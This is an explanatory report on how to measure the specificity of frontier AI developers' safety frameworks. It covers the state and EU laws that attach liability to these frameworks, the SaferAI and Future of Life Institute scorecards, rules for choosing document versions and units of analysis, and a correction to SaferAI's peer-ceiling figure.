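# Measuring how specific AI safety documents are, with scorecards and text analysis

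## What AI safety documents promise and what it means for them to be specific

A safety framework is a public document that sets out how an AI developer will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models, including future ones. One such risk is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had written one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

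A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies one model and reports its test results and the safeguards the developer added. Because the framework sets out the rules and the system card is the developer's account of how it applied them, anyone who wants to know whether a developer followed its rules has to read both.

How much a reader can learn from these frameworks depends on their wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined what all twelve frameworks commit each company to do. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or establish later whether it kept a promise.

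### The parts of a framework

A typical framework has five parts. It lists the risks it covers. It sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer treats it as dangerous. It attaches safeguards to each threshold, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and limit what users can get out of the model. A pause clause commits the developer to hold back a release, or stop development, if the safeguards are not ready. Finally, the framework specifies who decides.

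OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR reviewed, has all five. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and promises not to deploy the model until they do. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how each harm could occur.

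Not every framework is so complete. METR found safeguards on deployment and some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in nine each, and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts only measure whether an element is present. For example, METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but the sentence it quotes as evidence describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

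### What the law attaches to these texts

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to have frameworks. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full duties apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors and internal governance. If the developer materially changes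 the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which can appear in a system card.

Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. The law also bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and bans a large one from making such statements about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly bill analysis lists that exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty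 from $10 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it repeats most of California's wording, including the ban and its exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects. California's statute does not contain the words "in detail", a small difference that may matter.

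Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same ban, exception and scale of penalties as New York's law. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to undergo an annual independent audit begin a year later. Neither of the other states requires such an audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the developer must publish the report with redactions.

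The European Union's AI Act is binding. Developers can choose to follow the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models commit to adopting a framework, setting criteria for acceptable risk, and sending the AI Office a report on each model before it reaches the market. They publish summaries of these documents "as necessary". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers would begin on August 2, 2026.

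### Why liability may reward vague wording

Under all three state laws, the developer writes the rule that the state then enforces against it. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Suppose one company promises to finish its safety tests at least 30 days before a release, and another promises to finish them "in good time". If both finish 20 days before, the first has broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has not.

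In all three statutes, the good-faith exception applies only to false or misleading statements, so it does not protect a developer that honestly tries to keep a precise promise and fails. The developer has still not complied with its own framework, even if the severity of the lapse affects the size of the penalty.

Lawyered vagueness is imprecise or escapable wording that a developer chooses in order to reduce its legal exposure. Outsiders can observe the wording but seldom the motive. A developer can also reduce its exposure by staying silent. In environmental reporting this is called greenhushing, when a company keeps quiet about its climate goals so that nobody can accuse it of missing or exaggerating them. A LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the same worry about AI, that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking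 about catastrophic risk at all. A large developer must still address the ten required subjects, because failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation, but it can stop disclosing anything it used to volunteer beyond them.

The fines alone look too small to have much effect on how companies draft these documents. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear". Lawsuits under other laws may worry a company more. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps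 News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the complaint as one about deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on it yet, but companies that read it will check every sentence they publish about safety more carefully.

Vagueness also has innocent explanations. Microsoft writes in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that discretion may be pragmatic while technical questions remain open. Much of the wording they criticise predates SB 53, so fear of the law's penalties cannot fully explain it.

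There is also a serious case that the law makes these documents more specific. A developer that would rather publish nothing on a topic such as the internal use of its models now has to publish something, and in New York it will have to do so "in detail". The office that administers the RAISE Act can also make rules and consider further publication requirements. Signatories of the EU Code must define risk tiers that "are measurable". A developer can also limit the risk of making precise promises by amending any it no longer expects to keep, provided it publishes its reasons. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

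However, holding a company to its commitments does not make them detailed, and the legal texts do not firmly require detail. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, but it provides for only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes, in a passage that METR (2025) quotes in an annotated outline of a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It is too early to know which effect is larger, because one state law is less than a year old and two are not yet in force. Finding out will require a way to measure how specific the wording is.

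### Four parts of specificity

A text is specific to the extent that it lets an outsider tell in advance what the developer must do, and afterwards whether the developer did it. Specificity has four parts: precision, firmness, completeness and verifiability.

A statement is precise if a reader could measure its terms. OpenAI's threshold for biology specifies the user (a novice with basic technical training) and the baseline (the tools available in 2021), but not how much help counts as "meaningful". A number is the plainest form of precision, but a condition such as "the model can complete this named laboratory protocol without human help" can also be tested. Words like "severe" and "acceptable" are imprecise when no measurable condition defines them, and Stelling and colleagues found this problem in many thresholds.

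A commitment is firm if the developer says it "will" act. Discretionary language, such as "may", leaves the developer free to decide whether to act. Stelling and colleagues report that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development.

A complete commitment has a trigger, an action, an actor and a deadline. Amazon's framework states that when evaluations show a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". This specifies a trigger and an actor but no deadline. It only partly specifies the action, because "appropriate" could cover almost anything.

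Verifiability is whether an outsider could check that a developer kept its promise. It depends partly on the other three, but outsiders can't verify even a clear promise if all the evidence stays inside the company. OpenAI's pause clause depends on whether risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI makes that judgement. A developer can make a promise easier to verify by committing to publish the test result or show it to an auditor.

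Two sentences from frameworks that METR excerpted in December 2025 show that a promise can be specific in one respect and vague in another. Meta's framework states that if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The first page of xAI's framework introduces the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" to manage the safety of its models.

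| | Meta: "we will stop development" | xAI: "may utilize" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Partial. The threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario, with no figure or named test. | Partial. The sentence refers to quantitative thresholds but does not give them. |
| Firmness | High. | Low. xAI keeps the choice of whether to use them. |
| Completeness | Partial. There is a trigger and an action, but no named assessor and no deadline. | Low. There is an actor, but no trigger, definite action or deadline. |
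| Verifiability | Low. Outsiders cannot see the assessment, or whether mitigation was really impossible. | Low. No conduct by xAI would contradict the sentence. |

Other readers might score a cell or two one step higher or lower, but they would probably still agree that Meta's sentence is more specific because of its verb and structure. Counting numbers can be a misleading way to measure specificity, as the xAI case shows. METR notes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most developers do, but a company that says it "may" use a figure commits to very little.

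For comparison, this invented sentence does well on all four parts: "If a model answers more than 60% of the questions in a named public virology test correctly, the chief risk officer will suspend its release within two days and publish the score within thirty." Specificity is different from stringency, which is how demanding a commitment is. Changing 60% to 99% would leave the sentence just as specific but make the promise nearly worthless, because almost no model would trigger it. Conversely, "We will never accept an unreasonable risk" sounds strict but isn't specific enough for an outsider to check whether the promise was kept.

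The quality of a developer's process is also separate from how specific its framework is. The virology test might be a poor guide to real danger, in which case the company has made a firm commitment to a bad test. Another company might run excellent tests and describe them in two vague paragraphs. Compliance, meaning whether the officer did suspend the release, can't be determined by reading the framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that their own scores assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that documented commitments may not match practice. Vaguer frameworks are also easier to comply with, so a record of full compliance can mean that the developer behaved well or that it promised very little.

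Three published scorecards, which rate several developers on common criteria, already assess some of this. The nonprofit SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, scores the text of each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks. The website AI Lab Watch rates developers on what they do to avert extreme risks and counts published commitments as one kind of evidence.

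## Choosing the documents to score and fixing their versions

A developer's score depends partly on which of its documents the scorer read and when. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute made different choices, and developers have since made the choice more complicated by publishing second frameworks and revising the first ones every few weeks.

### Frameworks alone, or everything a developer publishes

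SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. In 2025, SaferAI scored only frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a system card or a paper may only describe what a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms to look for. If the current framework omits the practice, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything favours the large ones. Third, system cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, so they are hard to score consistently.

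The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses much wider evidence. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute gathered system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, interviews, testimony to governments and press reports, all dated up to June 3. It also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. This approach can pick up practices that no framework mentions, and the Institute credits investigative journalists with revealing some that companies had not disclosed. But the evidence is uneven. Companies control most of what outsiders see, and the Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

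SaferAI's narrower scope is better for measuring how specific a developer's commitments are, because developers make those commitments in their frameworks. Checking compliance still requires system cards. SaferAI's researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The simplest solution is to score both frameworks and system cards but never average their scores.

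Scorers who include only frameworks still need a rule for where a framework ends. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves much of the detail about planned safeguards to a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". A scorer could reasonably credit Anthropic with a commitment to maintain and publish the roadmap, because Anthropic states in the policy that it will. The goals in the roadmap should not count as promises, because Anthropic can change them.

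### When a developer keeps two frameworks

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). Anthropic said the FCF would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the RSP instead of the FCF because it considered the RSP more comprehensive.

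That choice favours Anthropic if the question is what the state can enforce. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher calls the FCF "significantly thinner" and argues that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the FCF "explains our approach to mitigations". Both descriptions can be true, because a company can explain its approach at length without promising a particular safeguard.

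The choice of document could move Anthropic out of first place in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI gave RSP 2.2 an overall score of 34%, the average of four equally weighted groups of criteria. The safeguards group scored 41%. As an illustration, if a scorer gave the FCF half as much for safeguards and the same for everything else, Anthropic's overall score would fall to 29%, below OpenAI's 33%. With nothing for safeguards, it would fall to 24%.

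OpenAI also now has two texts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under the California law. The older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's announcement. Other developers may also have more than one framework, so a scorer should check a company's legal and compliance pages before assuming it has only one.

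In OpenAI's pair, the binding text is vaguer only in places. Both documents define a dangerous level of help with biological weapons in almost the same way. The new document is quite precise about procedure. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The document is much less precise about safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate" ones, and the mitigations section does not tie any particular safeguard to any tier of risk. The document also states only that OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts.

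The date of a release can determine which text applies. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". According to Gallagher, the dispute concerned a passage that OpenAI called ambiguous, in which the Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards that a model with high cybersecurity capability needs. A complaint about a model released today would have to start from the Frontier Governance Framework instead.

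Scorers should therefore rate both texts and label each score as voluntary or binding. A comparison between companies has to use the same kind of text for each, since comparing Anthropic's compliance document with OpenAI's voluntary one would mostly measure the difference between the two kinds. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk management could still apply to a false claim in a voluntary text such as the RSP.

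### Fixing the version

A score applies only to the version of a document that was scored. SaferAI's 34% describes RSP 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, after SaferAI had stopped collecting evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the new version "substantially updated", and Gallagher reports that it dropped the core commitment to pause development, so the old score can't be assumed to apply to it.

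Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. A later edition's changelog shows that Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A scorecard that takes a few months to produce may be out of date by the time it is published.

When a company publishes a draft first, a scorer should rate the final text and keep the draft for comparison, because the final text may omit details that the draft included. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and a final framework that August. SaferAI's researchers found that the draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, although Gallagher writes that the draft consisted largely of placeholders.

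Public archives give some help in finding documents and identifying their versions. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks, with fields for the dates of publication and latest update. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, dates that document to December 18, 2023 and links to the official source. The entry also carries a notice that a second editor has not yet checked its summary, which is a good reason to score the original text instead of the summary.

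A developer's changelog is useful but not sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish one within 30 days of any "material" update to its Frontier Governance Framework, but it initially decides what is material. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a web page that tracks company conduct, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework without listing the change. The page is weak evidence for such a serious claim, but anyone who had saved both versions could check it in a few minutes with software that compares files line by line.

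The Midas Project tracks policy changes on a dashboard called Watchtower, but scorers should still save their own copy of every file they score and record its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a later download has a different hash, the file has changed, even if its version number is the same. The change may be trivial, such as a new date in the metadata, so scorers should then compare the texts to see whether the wording changed.

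Scorecards also have versions. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI last updated its ranking in July 2026, so two people who quote "the SaferAI score" for a company may be referring to different frameworks.

### Missing and withheld text

SaferAI leaves out developers that have no framework to score. It lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published anything. Leaving companies out makes the industry look better than it is. The median score among the twelve companies that SaferAI rated is 18%, but it would be 13.5% if the six that broke their promise counted as zeros.

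Scoring companies without a document as zero causes a different problem, because they then get the same score as a company that wrote pages of empty prose. The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks show how confusing this can become. xAI has a framework and received a D. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have none, but the first two received a D- and DeepSeek received an F. The Institute says the ratings of all three largely reflect Chinese regulation, which doesn't explain why DeepSeek's is lower. A reader who saw only the grades could not tell which of these companies had published a framework.

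A missing document must therefore be recorded separately from the wording scores, because it is evidence only that the company did not publish, whereas a vague framework is evidence of how the company chose to phrase its commitments. A regulator can ask a company with a vague framework to define its terms, but has to ask a company without a framework for a document. If missing and very vague frameworks both score zero, a company that publishes a very vague first framework will appear not to have changed.

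Some relevant text is not public. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Anthropic's RSP 3.0 also allows redactions in the roadmap and in its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Some documents go only to regulators. SB 53 requires developers to send catastrophic-risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of a longer framework that the company keeps under the EU Code of Practice. The longer text may be much more specific, but the public cannot check.

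Scorers can handle withheld passages fairly by reporting a range. Suppose a checklist has 20 items, and a framework is specific on eight, vague on nine and redacted on three. Its score is 40% if the redacted passages are all vague, and 55% if they are all specific. A wide range shows that the redactions matter, and the developer can narrow it by disclosing more. This method only works for passages that the developer has visibly marked as removed, so it can't account for documents whose existence is secret.

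### What to count as one item

The last choice is the unit of analysis, meaning the piece of text that receives a score. It can be a whole document, a section, a sentence or a single commitment.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both judge each document as a whole, letting scorers look anywhere in a framework for evidence on a given criterion or indicator. This suits questions such as whether a company has named a person responsible for risk, but it shows little about how the firmness of the wording varies between promises.

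Sections are easy to identify, but they can mix promises with other material. The central table in RSP 3.0 has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A scorer who treated the table as one unit could count those recommendations as Anthropic's promises.

Sentences are the easiest unit for a computer to count, and they cause trouble as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version that took effect that October, has examples of three different problems:

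- One sentence on governance contains three commitments: to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and to develop procedures for safety incidents.
- The promise to "routinely test models" appears in the summary and again in the main text, so a count of sentences would include it twice.
- The policy requires fuller testing when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had such testing. The phrase looks vague on its own, but the text that follows defines it as either a fourfold increase in a measure of computing power and algorithmic progress, or six months of accumulated improvements to the model.

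The best unit for measuring specificity is the single commitment. The scorer splits sentences that contain several commitments, merges repeated ones, and attaches any definition that a commitment relies on, even if it is pages away. This takes longer, and two people may split the same passage differently, so scorers need a written rule and some practice on the same text before they start. They should also record each commitment's section and page so that others can check their reading against the original.

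### A sample record

The record below is for the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored. A scorer would fill in a similar record for every document, including those a developer promised but never published, and a separate one for the FCF.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Title and version | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 |
| Type | Safety framework |
| Draft or final | Final |
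| In force | May 14, 2025 to February 24, 2026 |
| Replaced by | Version 3.0 |
| Legal status | Voluntary; the FCF became the compliance text for SB 53 |
| Availability | Public; list any redactions here, with the reason given |
| Related documents | FCF and system cards, each scored separately |
| Saved copy | Web address, date of download and hash of the file |
| Changes from version 2.1 | Those in Anthropic's changelog, then any others found by comparing the files |
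| Unit of analysis | Single commitment, with section and page |
| Published scores for this version | SaferAI, 34% overall |

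## Scoring a framework against a checklist: the SaferAI ratings

SaferAI scores each safety framework against 65 weighted criteria and combines the scores into a percentage. It also publishes the reason for every score, so a reader can trace a company's total back to the sentences it is based on.

### An earlier rubric with letter grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade these frameworks when only four companies had published one. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and robustness is whether it allows for uncertainty. The next three criteria are how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so. The last two are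 transparency to outsiders and scrutiny by third parties. The rubric breaks these criteria into 21 indicators. One indicator for credibility is whether a clear causal path leads from the framework's thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk.

Specificity mostly falls under transparency, which includes whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail. A vague framework could still score well on other parts of the rubric, because if a company promises almost nothing, its commitments are feasible and it will probably comply with them.

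Alaga and colleagues gave only sample grades and left it to others to apply the rubric. They suggested doing so through surveys of outside researchers, audits by people with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again. They also warned that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart, and that the rubric weights all seven criteria equally although some are probably more important than others.

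SaferAI asks narrower questions. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as robustness names a desirable property without specifying which practices would satisfy it. One of their own criteria is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area. The checklist for that criterion includes examples of how to express this limit, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and number of deaths for biological weapons. Two scorers are more likely to agree on whether a company has stated a limit than on whether its framework is "robust". However, a scorer can complete the whole checklist without deciding whether the framework would keep anyone safe, which is the first question in Alaga and colleagues' rubric.

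### How SaferAI scores a framework

The criteria adapt a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, published in 2025. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how the company looks for known and unknown dangers, and how it works out the steps by which each could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers risk tolerance and thresholds. SaferAI wants thresholds in pairs: one for how dangerous a model has become, and one for how well the safeguards must then work.
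- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of models and safeguards over time.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

Scorers choose one of seven values for each criterion.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
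| 25% | Some sign that the company has begun to think about it, with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

One criterion, for example, covers how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scores 100% because it sets an interval in both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 90% for promising to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all score 0%.

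The values are closer together at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing silence from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling passages. They acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. Averaging the values also assumes that the steps from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75% represent equal improvement, which nobody has shown.

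For the ratings in SaferAI's paper, one researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed many mistakes. But the reviewers worked from existing scores instead of scoring the documents independently, so the process doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, which is how much more often than chance independent raters give the same text the same score.

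SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, it publishes the relevant quotes, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the work themselves. This material comes to more than 100,000 words and covers a little over 100 pages of frameworks.

Scorers give lower marks for discretionary language, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". They use judgement to decide how much to deduct, and they can deduct just as much for other faults. On the criterion about pausing development, Meta's promise that it "will stop development" and xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" both score 50%. Meta loses marks because its trigger is narrow (the model must "uniquely enable" a threat), and xAI loses them because "may" doesn't commit it to act. A reader who saw only the scores would not know that Meta's wording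 is firmer.

The ratings also make an exception for the security measures that protect a model's weights, where a strong third-party check can count in full in place of the company's own description. Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that auditors can hold a company to account even without firm public promises. That is reasonable for a rating of risk management, but it means a company can score well on the security criteria while its published text stays vague.

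### From 65 scores to one percentage

The scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 show how the calculation works. SaferAI had four criteria for decision-making, and Anthropic scored as follows:

- 25% for naming an owner for each major risk
- 0% for having a management committee on risk
- 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model
- 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents

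The four scores have equal weight, so Anthropic's score for decision-making was (25 + 0 + 75 + 75) / 4 = 43.75%, which rounds to 44%.

Decision-making makes up 25% of risk governance. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight make up 20% each, culture 10% and transparency 5%. Anthropic's scores for those five were 35%, 50%, 50%, 63% and 72%. Its governance score was therefore:

(0.25 × 44) + (0.20 × 35) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.10 × 63) + (0.05 × 72) = 47.9, or 48%.

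Governance is a quarter of the total, so it contributed 12 of Anthropic's 35 points overall.

Because the rating has so many layers, a single criterion has little effect on the overall score. If Anthropic had described a management risk committee well enough to score 75% instead of 0%, its decision-making score would have risen from 44% to 63% and its governance score from 48% to 53%, but its overall score would have risen by only 1.2 points.

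SaferAI's researchers weighted each criterion by how important they think it is for managing risk. They were not trying to measure specificity. Five criteria in the current list require figures: two on risk tolerance, one on danger thresholds and two on safeguards. Multiplying the weights through gives these five about 8.6% of the overall score, so a framework without a single quantified threshold could in principle score 91%. Covering the main known risks is worth 5% on its own, while a numerical target for the safeguards on a released model is worth less than 1%, about the same as a "strong tone from the top".

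The overall percentage is therefore a poor measure of specificity. The scores on individual criteria are much more useful.

### What the scores show about the wording

Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies these scores:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
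| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
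| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These are low marks against a demanding standard, which SaferAI describes as aspirational. A score of 18% does not mean that 18% of a framework is specific.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The pause criterion carries 3.25% of the total, so moving one company from 25% to 50% on it would add 0.8 points. A single debatable judgement could therefore remove most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The gap between those two and the rest is much less sensitive to any one judgement, since no other company scores within nine points of them.

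Companies are least specific about how much risk they will accept. Of the twelve, Meta scores highest on risk tolerance, with 22%. SaferAI's ideal is a severity combined with a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Some companies give a severity. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But neither says what probability of such a disaster it would accept.

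Companies do little better at putting numbers on their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Eight score 10% or less, and the other four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and the start-up Magic) score 25%. One of OpenAI's thresholds includes a number. It applies when AI lets the company make a generational improvement in its models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. More often, a framework refers only to an undefined "meaningful uplift" in what a malicious user could do.

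No company scores above 10% for quantified thresholds on deployment safeguards. SaferAI suggests, for example, keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safeguards) below 1%. OpenAI scores 75% for describing in words what these safeguards must achieve, including resistance to jailbreaks and detection of harmful use, but it doesn't say how much resistance is enough.

The wording on security is much more precise. Amazon spends nearly three pages on how it protects model weights, including which encryption standards it uses, and scores 74%, while the best score for deployment safeguards is 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice, while deployment teams have little comparable to draw on. This fits the innocent explanation of vagueness better than the legal one, because Amazon made several precise promises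 about encryption even though breaking them would also carry legal risk.

### The peer ceiling

A company could write a much better framework just by copying its rivals. Stelling and colleagues take the highest score any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combine those scores using the usual weights. They call the result the "peer ceiling" and report it in their results section as 51%, almost three times the median.

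The ceiling weakens the excuse that firmer commitments are impractical, because some company has already published the text behind each score in it. However, 24 of the 65 best scores belong only to companies outside the five that SaferAI's researchers regard as leading in capabilities. The researchers point out that those companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

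The figure itself needs a correction. Earlier versions of the preprint gave the ceiling as 54%, and the abstract of the latest version still does. The 51% is the average of ceilings of 47%, 28%, 54% and 75% for the four dimensions, and the 28%, for risk analysis and evaluation, looks like a mistake. It is OpenAI's own score, the highest of any single company in that dimension, whereas a ceiling should combine the best scores from different companies. The paper's appendix gives ceilings of 23% for risk tolerance and 48% for the thresholds and pause policies that put it into practice, which have weights of 35% and 65%. The ceiling for the whole dimension should therefore be:

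(0.35 × 23) + (0.65 × 48) = 39%.

Replacing 28% with 39% brings the overall ceiling back to 54%. The apparent drop comes from the calculation, so it isn't evidence that the industry's best commitments got weaker.

The correction also affects one of the paper's interpretations. With a ceiling of 28%, the median company scores only 11 points below the best available practice in risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that better methods may not exist yet. With a ceiling of 39%, the gap is 22 points. Companies may still lack good methods for estimating the risk from AI, but they can learn more from each other than the 11-point gap implies.

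### Comparing one edition with another

SaferAI has published ratings since October 2024, but the first edition can't be used to track which companies are improving. It graded companies out of 5 on all their public documents. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, an article in TIME, reports that it covered six companies and that xAI came last with zero. SaferAI's post about that system, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, describes every company as far from "strong", which required a grade above 4.

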